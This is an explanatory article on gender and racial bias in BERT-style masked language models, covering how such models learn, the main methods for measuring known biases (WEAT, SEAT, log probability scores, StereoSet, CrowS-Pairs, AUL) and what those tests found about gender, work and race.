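# Gender and racial bias in BERT-style language models, and how auditors find biases nobody has listed

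## BERT-style models and the biases their builders did not expect

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (a transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models). BERT turns text into numbers that other software can use to search, sort or label documents, rather than holding conversations. It learned to do this by guessing hidden words in a large collection of books and encyclopedia articles. Many later models work the same way and are called masked language models, encoder models or BERT-style models. The texts they learn from describe people differently depending on gender and race, and the models learn some of these patterns, which researchers call biases, along with the grammar. Researchers have several ways to measure a bias they already suspect,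 but finding one that nobody suspects is much harder.

*We Teach A.I. Systems Everything, Including Our Biases* (Metz, 2019), a New York Times article of 11 November, described an experiment by Robert Munro, a computer scientist who had earlier overseen language technology at Amazon Web Services. Munro gave BERT 100 English words, including "jewelry", "baby", "horses" and "money". BERT associated 99 of them, all except "mom", more with men than with women.

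The number is striking, but it is not enough to tell whether the model links jewelry with men specifically or tends to choose male words whenever it has to name a person. Metz also does not report what sentences Munro used. The model associated even "jewelry" and "baby" with men, which suggests that the general tendency explains much of the result.

Munro also examined two commercial services, from Google and Amazon Web Services, that businesses use to add language processing to their software. Both recognised "his" as a pronoun but missed "hers". Amazon corrected the fault after Munro pointed it out, and Google said it was working on a fix. Commenters on the Language Hat blog post *A.I.: “Hers” Isn’t a Pronoun* added from Munro's write-up that the services had also failed on "mine", and that the problem came partly from training on newspapers, which favour some words and constructions over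 others. One commenter noted that English uses "his" both before a noun ("his book") and on its own ("the book is his"), but splits these uses between "her" and "hers" for women. "Hers" therefore has less chance to appear in any text, sexist or not.

The article's other main episode concerns Primer, a San Francisco start-up where John Bohannon was director of science. Bohannon's team had used BERT to build a tool that classifies headlines and tweets as positive or negative. Businesses use such tools to inform stock trades. After training it, Bohannon was surprised to find that it classified almost any text containing the word "Trump" as negative, even when the content was flattering. "We found an obvious bias," Bohannon told Metz. "But how many others are in there?" Bohannon said computer scientists would have to develop the skills of a biologist, who studies a working cell without having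 designed it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Metz that even the people who build these systems do not understand their behaviour.

### How BERT learns from hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained BERT in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). The first, pre-training, used about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The books were largely self-published and, according to Metz, included romance novels, mysteries and science fiction. Nobody labelled this text. Software split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and picked 15% of them at random for the model to predict. It replaced most of these with a mask, a placeholder that hides the original token.

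In Metz's example of the task, the model has to fill the gap in "I want to ____ that car because it is cheap". The best clue, "because it is cheap", comes after the gap. A model that reads only from left to right, as the GPT models do, would have to predict the missing word from "I want to" alone. BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, which is what "bidirectional" in its name means.

The model's answer is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the masked position the network computes a score s for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

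P(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

Here w is the candidate word and the sum runs over all 30,000 tokens. In the car sentence, we would expect "buy" to get a large share of the probability and "sell" a smaller one. These probabilities make the model convenient to audit, because anyone can write a sentence with a gap and compare the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she".

*Quantifying Gendered Names Using AI*, an online essay, reports a test of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on a sentence about the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher. When a mask replaced "her" before "abrupt and contentious departure", the model gave "his" a probability of 77% and "her" 22%. The essay attributes this to the scarcity of Eritrean names in the English text that such models learn from. That may well be right, but the sentence also mentions Google and a job as technical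 co-lead, and a result from one sentence cannot show which words made "his" more likely.

A model can learn a gender bias without anyone writing a rule about gender. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters (110 million in the smaller BERT, 340 million in the larger) so that the right word would have had a higher probability. Suppose that "programmer" occurs near "he" more often than near "she" in the training text. Then raising the probability of "he" near "programmer" makes the guesses better on average, so training will raise it. On the hidden-word task, this is the same kind of success as learning that people buy cheap cars.

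### Word vectors, static and contextual

The network represents each word as a word vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT). Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors.

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one static vector, the same wherever the word appeared. BERT computes a new, contextual vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. For example, in the search query "Do estheticians stand a lot at work?", which Metz quotes, a static system gives "stand" the same numbers as in "a fruit stand", while BERT gives it different ones. With BERT, Google's search engine began to answer this query with a page on the physical demands of skin-care jobs.

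Contextual vectors are harder to check for bias than static ones. With static vectors, an auditor can check once whether the vector for "programmer" lies closer to "he" or to "she". BERT has no single vector for "programmer", so the auditor must supply a sentence, and the choice of sentence can affect the answer. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by returning to the hidden-word task. They gave BERT "____ is a programmer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", after correcting for how likely each word was in that position anyway. Their Carnegie Mellon University paper, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, is the one behind Metz's remark that BERT links programming with men.

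### How an association reaches a product

Few people need a model that only fills gaps in sentences. The commercial value comes from the second stage, fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt the pre-trained model to a downstream task such as judging sentiment. This method has changed little since 2018, and a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still presents it as standard for encoders.

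To build a sentiment tool, engineers replace the part of the network that guesses words with a small classification layer. They feed in texts that people have labelled positive or negative. The network condenses each text into one vector C, the new layer multiplies C by a table of weights W with one row per label, and a softmax turns the result into a probability for each label. Training then adjusts W and all the older parameters together so that the predictions match the labels people gave.

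With two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, the new layer has 1,536 weights, while the tool inherits some 110 million parameters from pre-training. The labelled datasets are small too. Devlin and colleagues' sentiment task had 67,000 training examples, and their smallest task had 2,500. They could fine-tune BERT for any of their tasks in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. Fine-tuning can change the inherited parameters, but it puts little pressure on the model to remove an association that does not interfere with predicting the labels. If the vector for a text carries information about gender, the new layer can use it, even though nobody mentioned gender during fine-tuning.

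Kurita and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained a classifier on top of BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun refers to the first of two people named in a passage, the second, or neither. The training set held 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns from Wikipedia, of which 103 male and 98 female pronouns referred to neither person. A classifier that learned only from these examples should therefore have answered "neither" slightly more often for male pronouns. Instead, theirs gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). In practice, such a system is slightly more likely to miss references to women in a text.

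They attribute the gap to BERT, since the training set was balanced. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because equal counts do not guarantee equally easy passages, and Wikipedia's passages about women may be written in ways that make pronouns harder to follow. However, another result supports their reading. The classifier put a higher probability on "neither" for women when the passage was about a topic that BERT associates with men. The correlation was weak (0.207) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

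The source of the bias in Bohannon's tool is less clear. The link between "Trump" and negative sentiment could have come from the books and Wikipedia pages used in the first stage. It could equally have come from the second stage, if most of the labelled headlines that mentioned Trump were negative and the name alone became a good predictor of the label. Metz does not report that anyone traced it. The difference matters in practice because inspecting the labelled headlines would expose only the second cause, and testing BERT on its own would expose only the first.

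### Bias, unfairness and lists

Here, "bias" means a systematic difference in a model's output or representation that is associated with a group or an attribute. The term is descriptive, not an accusation as it is in everyday speech. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what the model is for.

By this definition, BERT's link between "mom" and women is a bias, though nobody would want to remove it. The link between "programmer" and men may roughly match how often the words occur together in print. That link does little harm in a model that guesses missing words in old novels, but a good deal in one that screens résumés, the use that worries Kurita and colleagues. The "Trump" fault makes the tool give wrong results and could cost a trader money, but it is not obvious whom it treats unjustly.

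People can agree that a bias exists and still disagree about what anyone is obliged to do about it. Commenters at Language Hat disagreed in this way about a well-known case in which an image search for "unprofessional haircut" returned pictures of Black women with natural hair. One of them, who had done academic work on automated decisions, argued that the results reflected what people write online and that suppressing them was "a pure judgment call". Another replied that Google plainly ought to fix it. Neither disputed the pattern. Measurement can establish whether a pattern exists and how strong it is, but it can't settle whether Google should fix it.

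Biases also differ in how they are found. A listed bias is one that an auditor names before testing. Munro, for example, tested 100 words but chose the question, men or women, before starting. An unlisted bias is one that no one had named before a search found it. Bohannon noticed the "Trump" problem only after the tool existed, and a conventional checklist of gender, race and religion would not have included it.

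The label describes the search rather than the bias itself. Once somebody has noticed the "Trump" effect, they can easily test for it by putting other politicians' names into the same headline and seeing whether the verdict changes. The hard part is thinking of the name. The pronoun failure is a less obvious example of the same problem. A checklist for gender would catch the failure on "hers" but would not include "mine", so an auditor who relied on it would report a gender problem when the fault was partly about a class of pronouns.

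### Where BERT-style models run now

These biases still matter because chatbots have not replaced BERT for many jobs. When Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor, ModernBERT, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, they noted with some surprise that many working systems still ran on older encoders, quite often the original BERT. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), the announcement from ModernBERT's makers, put BERT's downloads at more than 68 million a month, the second-highest figure on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page still showed 41.8 million downloads for the most popular of the original versions. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because one automated system can download the same file many times. But theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, also reports that downloads in 2026 are concentrated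 in smaller, older models that companies have already built into their products.

People use BERT-style models, which are encoders, mostly because they are cheap to run. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) cites this low cost and the models' high quality for their size. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of encoders and text-generating models with matched sizes and training, in which the encoders did better at classification and retrieval and the generators did better at writing.

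Newer encoders still learn by predicting hidden words, but much else about them has changed. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, and Warner and colleagues masked 30% of tokens instead of 15%. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, several hundred times as much text as the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, October 2026) reported the best results so far for a single encoder on both classification and retrieval.

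Encoders are now used to moderate content, find personal details in documents for privacy compliance, and catch toxic requests before a chatbot answers them. When a chatbot looks things up, encoders pick the passages that the larger model reads. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses an encoder to flag statements in the chatbot's answer that the retrieved passages do not support. Park and colleagues also list two uses in training the large models themselves. Encoders filter the text those models learn from, and they score candidate answers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. A bias in a small encoder can therefore affect a chatbot that contains no part of BERT.

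## How a known bias is measured in a masked language model

An auditor who suspects that a model links programming with men can examine the vectors it computes for words or the probabilities it assigns to words that could fill a masked position. Researchers tried vectors first because a test for them already existed when BERT came out. The test gave confusing results on BERT, so they turned to the probabilities, first in short template sentences and later in sentences people wrote for the purpose.

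### Comparing vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the reverse, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which things people associate with each other. Instead of speed, WEAT uses the closeness of word vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

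The test needs four lists of words. Two hold the targets, for example men's names (X) and women's names (Y), and two hold the attributes, for example career words (A) and family words (B). Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means the name is closer to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic is the total score of the men's names minus the total score of the women's names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used lists because most words have several meanings, so comparing any single pair is noisy.

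The effect size expresses the gap between the two groups of names in standard deviations:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

It cannot exceed 2, a value it reaches only if all the men's names share one score and all the women's names share another.

A permutation test then checks whether the gap could be an accident of the word lists. The auditor pools the names, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way (or in a large random sample of ways), and recomputes the gap each time. If the gender of the names made no difference, the real gap would be typical of the gaps these splits produce. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a larger gap than the real one.

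Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested GloVe, whose static vectors came from 840 billion tokens of web text. They found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of men's and women's names with career and family, and 1.41 for that of European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The corresponding studies of people had found 0.72 and 1.17. These figures don't show that GloVe is more prejudiced than people, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. Its effect sizes measure how consistently a pattern holds across the words on a list, not how much individual writers differ. A comparison with outside data is more informative. The closeness of 50 occupation words to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States.

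Applying WEAT to BERT requires a sentence for each word. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "That is Tia." Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies WEAT's formulas to vectors that each represent a whole sentence. For BERT, this is the vector at a special marker that opens every input.

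BERT showed little sign of racial or gender bias in these SEAT tests. The link between flowers and pleasantness was significant even after a multiple-testing correction (effect size 0.62), but the effect was only 0.05 for European American and African American names and 0.08 for gender and career. May and colleagues warned against concluding that BERT is unbiased, because in their view SEAT can detect the presence of a bias but not its absence.

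May and colleagues had reason to distrust the low numbers, because two similar tests gave different results with BERT. One pairs men and women with mathematics and the arts, and the other pairs them with science and the arts. The tests use lists of the same size and concern nearly the same stereotype, so they ought to agree. With averaged GloVe vectors, both gave p = 10⁻⁵. With BERT, one gave 10⁻⁵ and the other 0.14. May and colleagues suggested that the templates may carry more meaning than they seem to, or that cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for vectors like BERT's.

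### Comparing probabilities in a template

Kurita and colleagues dropped the cosine and measured the task BERT was trained on. Their log probability bias score takes five steps:

1. Write a simple sentence that contains a target and an attribute, such as "he is a programmer".
2. Mask the target, giving "____ is a programmer", and read off the probability of "he". This is p_target.
3. Mask the attribute too, giving "____ is a ____", and read off the probability of "he" again. This is p_prior, the model's tendency to put "he" in that position whatever the job.
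4. Take ln(p_target / p_prior), which shows how far the word "programmer" has raised or lowered the probability of "he".
5. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the one for "he".

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Sentence | P(he) | P(she) | ln ratio, he | ln ratio, she | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ____ is a ____ (prior) | 0.40 | 0.20 | | | |
| ____ is a programmer | 0.60 | 0.10 | ln(1.5) = 0.41 | ln(0.5) = −0.69 | 1.10 |
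| ____ is a librarian | 0.36 | 0.30 | ln(0.9) = −0.11 | ln(1.5) = 0.41 | −0.51 |

With no job in the sentence, "he" is twice as likely as "she". With "programmer", it is six times as likely. That is three times the starting ratio, so the corrected score is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. With "librarian", the raw probabilities still favour "he", but only by a ratio of 1.2. This is below the starting ratio of 2, so the corrected score is negative and the word counts as female.

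*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) examines the two halves of a score separately. A negative half means that the attribute has made the target word less likely. In the invented case of "programmer", the bias would come more from the drop for "she" (0.69) than from the rise for "he" (0.41).

Within one template the prior is the same for every job, so the correction subtracts the same amount from each score (here ln 2, or 0.69). This can change how many words fall on the male side of zero, but not which of two jobs scores as more male.

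Munro's figure of 99 words out of 100 is such a count. A year later Munro, writing as Robert Monarch, published a fuller version of the test with Morrison in *Detecting Independent Pronoun Bias with Partially-Synthetic Data Generation* (Monarch and Morrison, 2020). They had BERT suggest things a person might possess and kept the 104 that made grammatical sentences. They put these words into 57 sentence patterns, such as "the camera is ____", and divided the probability of "his" by that of "hers". "His" scored higher than both "hers" and "theirs" for 103 of the 104 words.

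They did not divide by a prior, the probabilities BERT gives when the noun is masked too. In their illustration of the method, "his" has a probability of 0.25 and "hers" 0.12 for a house, a ratio of about 2.1. If the ratio with the noun masked were also 2.1, "house" would have no male association of its own, and if it were 3, "house" would lean female. The ratio with the noun masked is probably high, since "his" has two grammatical roles and "hers" only one. So we would expect a strong general preference for "his" to produce a raw count near 100%, whatever BERT has learned about houses or cameras. The 2019 test may have differed in detail, but nothing in Metz's account suggests that Munro corrected for a prior then.

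To explain the general preference, Monarch and Morrison used a different baseline, the training text. For 92 of the 104 words, the model's ratio was at least three standard errors above the highest ratio they measured in Wikipedia and the books. BERT therefore exaggerates the imbalance in the text it was trained on. This is a bias in the descriptive sense, and it would matter in a program that completes people's sentences. But we can't conclude from the uncorrected count that BERT links any particular noun with men. Correcting the count would not necessarily produce an even split either, since Kurita and colleagues found that most job titles leaned male even after the correction.

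### WEAT and the new score on the same five biases

Kurita and colleagues tried both methods on five associations already known from studies of people. For WEAT they took each word's vector from BERT's final layer, using template sentences. These are the effect sizes, with an asterisk where p was below 0.01:

| Association | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability bias score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
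| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male/female, mathematics/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male/female, science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

None of the five associations in BERT was significant when measured with WEAT, but all five were with the new score. Kurita and colleagues concluded that BERT contains these biases and that their method is more sensitive to them than WEAT.

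The first conclusion is well supported. The second needs some care because the two methods used different words and, in the row on race, did not have the same chance of reaching significance. WEAT's effect in that row is larger than the new score's, but only the new score's is significant. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, so WEAT compared five names a side. Ten names can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the real split has to be among the two or three most extreme to reach p below 0.01. The new score's permutation test used the pleasant and unpleasant words instead, and the original lists have 25 of each. For the new score, the names were also replaced with "black" and "white", because many of the original targets made the templates ungrammatical.

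That explanation fits the career row less well. The original lists for that row have eight words each for names and attributes, and the effect more than doubled, from 0.50 to 1.13. This result and the disagreement that May and colleagues found between near-identical tests are together a fair reason to prefer probabilities to cosines for BERT.

Researchers still use the score. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) applies it, including the prior, to gender and personality traits. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) applies it to other European languages, using templates reduced to a target followed by an attribute.

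### Scoring sentences that people wrote

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, objected that templates don't reflect how people talk, and that earlier tests could handle only single-word terms, which excludes "construction worker". They paid crowd workers in the United States to write more natural examples. Each worker received a term for a group and wrote a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Five other workers classified the options, and *StereoSet* includes only the 83% of examples on which at least three of them agreed.

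The dataset has 16,995 such triplets covering 321 terms in four domains: gender, profession, race and religion. In half of them, the options are whole follow-up sentences. In the other half, the options are words that fill a gap, and BERT can score these without modification. The auditor compares the log probability of each option, taking the average over the pieces when the tokeniser splits a word.

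Nadeem and colleagues compute two percentages from these comparisons. The stereotype score, ss, is the share of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so they add a language modelling score, lms, the share of cases in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one. They then combine the two:

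icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The smaller BERT had a language modeling score (lms) of 85.4 and a stereotype score (ss) of 58.3, which give a combined score of 71.2 out of 100. The combined score is a poor guide to bias on its own. The smaller RoBERTa had almost no preference for stereotypes (an ss of 50.5), but its combined score was lower than BERT's, at 67.5, because it chose the nonsense option more often.

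The ideal score of 50 is also debatable. In the item "The chef made ____ food", "delicious" is the stereotype and "disgusting" is the anti-stereotype, and Nadeem and colleagues concede that a good model should probably prefer "delicious". The dataset is still used, for instance in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026).

StereoSet also has the problem that Kurita's prior was meant to solve. It compares two different words in the same gap, and the model may give one a higher probability simply because it is more common. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by keeping the words that identify the group visible and scoring all the others.

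The dataset consists of pairs of sentences. A crowd worker wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then copied it and changed only the words that identify the group. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second changes "female" to "male". Workers who were short of ideas could start from a line of fiction, and they earned an extra dollar for every four examples that covered four different types of bias. Five other people judged each pair, and a pair needed three of six votes, counting the writer's, to be kept. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 were kept, covering nine types of bias, and about a third of them concern race.

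Scoring all the other words requires a way to score a sentence, which is easy for a model that reads from left to right: multiply the probability of each word given the words before it. A masked model offers no such chain. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes the usual substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The auditor masks the first token, records the log probability of the right answer given everything else in the sentence, restores the token, moves on to the next one and adds up the results:

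PLL(S) = Σ_i ln P(w_i | all the other tokens of S)

The sum is called "pseudo" because it is not the logarithm of any real probability of the sentence. The words help to predict one another, so the sum counts the same evidence more than once.

The method also gives words too high a score when the tokeniser splits them. For example, if "hispanic" is split into "his" and "panic" and the auditor masks only "his", the visible "panic" makes "his" much easier to predict. Kauf (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrects this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. This choice can change results even on tightly matched pairs of sentences.

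Nangia and colleagues add up the model's scores for only the words that the two sentences share. For "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", they mask "ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend" in turn, leaving the name and pronoun visible. This keeps the rarity of "Shaniqua" from directly lowering the second sentence's total. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total. BERT scored 60.5, where 50 would mean no overall preference. In 19 cases out of 20, a model choosing at random would score within about 2.5 points of 50, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the percentage counts small and large preferences equally, so it doesn't measure how strong BERT's preferences are. It also doesn't mean that 60.5% of BERT's output is biased.

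### Leaving every word visible

Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Unmasking the Mask*, argued that masking distorts these scores. Hiding a word removes information the model would normally have, so its guesses may be poor. On StereoSet, BERT's top guess matched one of the two listed answers only 2.2% of the time. The auditor also hides different words at each step, so the model never scores the sentence as a whole. Most products don't mask words either. A sentiment tool, for example, receives the complete text.

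Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the full sentence and reads off the probability it assigns to each word at that word's own position:

AUL(S) = (1/n) Σ_i ln P(w_i | S), where n is the number of tokens

In practice, the model can't simply copy its input and give every word a probability of 1, because the sentence passes through vectors that lose some of the information. BERT recovered 92.2% of the tokens in StereoSet's sentences. This fell by about 30 percentage points when Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, which suggests that BERT uses the context. A variant, AULA, gives more weight to words with higher attention weights in the network.

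The low accuracy with masks is weaker evidence than it appears, because many words could complete "The chess player was ____". Even when a model predicts neither of the listed answers, the difference between the probabilities it gives them can be meaningful. The argument based on how products use the model is harder to rebut.

BERT's measured bias depends considerably on the scoring method. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences, the version of BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala tested scored 58.6 with the original method and 52.9 with AUL. On StereoSet, its score fell from 57.3 to 50.3, which is indistinguishable from no preference. RoBERTa's scores fell much less, from 65.5 to 62.4 on CrowS-Pairs and from 62.0 to 59.1 on StereoSet.

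Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older methods overestimate bias. As support, they tested how well each score separates the CrowS-Pairs sentences that most annotators considered biased from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, AUL scored 0.68 and AULA 0.71, against 0.57 for the CrowS-Pairs method and 0.45 for StereoSet's. This is decent evidence that the new scores pick out the right sentences, but it does not show whether BERT's overall level is nearer 53 or 59, because there is no independent measurement of that level.

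Auditors may also want to know whether further training has made a model more biased. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) proposes measures of this, and reports that they are more accurate than earlier scores at estimating the biases that retraining adds.

### What the auditor has to supply

All of these tests start from choices a person made. WEAT and SEAT need two groups, two sets of attributes and a list of words for each. The log probability bias score needs a pair of targets, an attribute and a template. Monarch and Morrison used BERT to suggest the nouns, but they chose the pronouns and sentence patterns themselves.

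The crowdsourced datasets still depend on people's choices, but spread them over hundreds of people. Nadeem and colleagues chose the four domains and the terms before the workers wrote any sentences. Nangia and colleagues took their nine types of bias from a US government list of characteristics protected in employment, and their workers wrote down stereotypes they already knew. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the resulting dataset centres on the United States, and that its short, isolated sentences can't capture biases that emerge over a longer text.

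Biases against intersectional groups are easy to miss when each type of bias is treated separately. May and colleagues had to build a specific test for the stereotype of the angry Black woman, because separate tests for race and gender would not reveal it. CrowS-Pairs workers could write about the same stereotype, but had to label it as only one type of bias.

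## What the tests found on gender and race, and how far to trust them

The studies in this section mostly measured four encoders from 2018 and 2019, namely BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and ALBERT, which saves memory by reusing weights across its layers. Even the most recent study, from 2025, tested only these four families. We therefore can't assume the scores hold for newer encoders such as ModernBERT, which was trained on far more text of a different kind.

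There is solid evidence that BERT associates most jobs more strongly with men than with women, and that these associations roughly follow the division of labour between the sexes in the United States. The evidence also points towards racial bias, but it is weaker. Rankings of models from most to least biased are much less reliable, because they change with the test.

### Men, women and work

Kurita and colleagues applied their corrected score to long lists of words, with "he" and "she" as the targets. The words that leaned male included 88.5% of job titles, 84.0% of skills, 80.0% of positive personality traits and 78.9% of negative ones.

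The two figures for traits are almost the same, so there is no sign here that BERT associates flattering words specifically with men. Adding nearly any description seems to favor "he" over "she". The correction does not prevent this, because the scores of real words need not balance around the prior. Much of the 88.5% therefore probably reflects a general tendency to treat a person as male, with a smaller part specific to work.

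Such a tendency is unsurprising given the training text. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted the sentences with gendered pronouns in the two text collections used to train BERT. In Wikipedia, 16.3 million sentences contained "he", "him" or "his", and 4.8 million contained "she", "her" or "hers". The counts were closer in the collection of books, at 18.7 million and 13.5 million.

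In their counts, even jobs held mostly by women appeared in Wikipedia about 3.4 times as often with a male pronoun as with a female one. These jobs appeared in 3.39% of male-pronoun sentences and 3.39% of female-pronoun sentences, but there are far more male-pronoun sentences. For jobs held mostly by men, the ratio was about 5.8. These figures are rough because the pronoun and the job in a sentence may belong to different people. Still, a model that learned only these ratios would favour "he" for both groups of jobs, and more strongly for jobs held mostly by men.

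An auditor can separate the general habit from associations with particular jobs by comparing jobs with one another. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* compares 60 occupations chosen from US labour statistics: 20 held almost entirely by women, 20 held almost entirely by men and 20 split about evenly. The study combined these occupations with 18 words for people, such as "my mother" and "this man", in five sentence templates, in English and in German. The table gives the average change in the log probability of the person word when the job is visible. A positive number means the job made the person word more likely.

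| Women's share of the job in the US | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88–99% | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| 49–53% | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| 1–3% | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

In English, BERT's gender associations match the workforce for jobs held mostly by men and jobs held mostly by women. The workforce cannot explain the result in the middle row, where women hold half of the jobs. Naming one of these jobs cut the probability of a female word to about 70% of its starting level (e to the power −0.35) and left male words almost unchanged. The study concludes that the default worker is male unless a job is typically done by women. This is the best single piece of evidence for a gender stereotype in BERT because it can be checked against workforce data.

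The German columns look quite different and are easy to misread. All the numbers are positive, the female words score higher than the male ones, and the type of job makes hardly any difference. German job titles usually mark the person's gender, so a female firefighter is a "Feuerwehrfrau". Once the title is visible, the model can predict from grammar alone that the missing word is "mother" and not "father". The score therefore measures grammatical agreement, which hides any stereotype the German model has learned. The study does not claim social bias from these numbers, and it warns that a method that works in English may fail even in a closely related language.

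*UnMASKed* (Parra, 2024) covered a wider range of work, with 100 prompts for each of seven fields. Parra compared the probabilities of male and female pronouns using an effect size that runs from 0 (female always higher) to 1 (male always higher), with 0.5 as neutral. BERT scored 1.00 for science and engineering, 0.99 for finance and 0.94 for sports. Only fashion, at 0.16, leaned female. BERT also favoured male pronouns for art and design (0.80) and service management (0.91), which Parra had classed as stereotypically female. The scores are based on raw probabilities with no prior subtracted, so they all include BERT's general preference for "he", which probably explains the results for art and design and for service management.

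Parra also tested multilingual versions of the models, which were closer to neutral in 14 of 21 comparisons. This could reflect reduced bias, as Parra interprets it, or the models may have learned less about English job words because they were trained on about a hundred languages. RoBERTa's low stereotype score on StereoSet similarly came with a greater tendency to choose nonsense.

### Which model is most biased?

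*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score for comparing models, MALoR (mean absolute log of ratio). It uses 60 occupations and 51 sentence patterns, such as "____ dreams of being a good engineer". For each sentence, it takes the base-2 logarithm of the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", so 1 means "he" is twice as likely as "she" and −1 means it is half as likely. It averages these values over the 51 sentences for each occupation, drops the minus signs so that male and female leanings can't cancel out, and averages over the occupations. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means that BERT gives one pronoun about twice the probability of the other in a typical job.

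They ran the test three times, with different sentences for each pair of terms. Scores for names are missing for models whose vocabulary lacked too many of those names.

| Model | he/she | his/her | Men's/women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.37 |
| BERT, larger | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.82 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1.64 | 1.58 | – |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.79 | 1.81 | – |
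| ALBERT, smaller | 0.62 | 2.58 | – |
| ALBERT, larger | 0.25 | 2.26 | – |

Every model has a gender preference by this measure, and the larger BERT favours one of "he" and "she" over the other by nearly four to one. But the models' ranking depends on the pair of pronouns. The smaller RoBERTa has the second-highest score for "he" and "she" and the lowest for "his" and "her", while the smaller ALBERT moves from second lowest to highest. Scores don't consistently rise or fall with model size either. With "he" and "she", the larger BERT scores higher than the smaller one, but the larger RoBERTa and ALBERT score lower than their smaller versions.

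Hossain and colleagues argue that averaging over 51 sentences makes their score less dependent on wording than earlier scores. This holds for small changes in wording, but nearly all the sentences describe somebody's ambition or praise somebody's career. The average is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats an engineer in other contexts, such as being late for work. One of the "his/her" patterns also includes "his profession" later in the same sentence, which reveals the pronoun the model is supposed to predict. The score also doesn't adjust for a model's prior preference for one pronoun, so it can't distinguish a model that associates nursing with women and engineering with men from one that prefers "he" everywhere.

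*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) handles the problem of wording differently. It treats templates as a sample from the many that an auditor might have written, and includes the variation between them in the statistics. When it repeated earlier template studies this way, the biases kept their direction and rough size, with small to medium effects. So the choice of wording adds a good deal of uncertainty, but it did not create the earlier findings.

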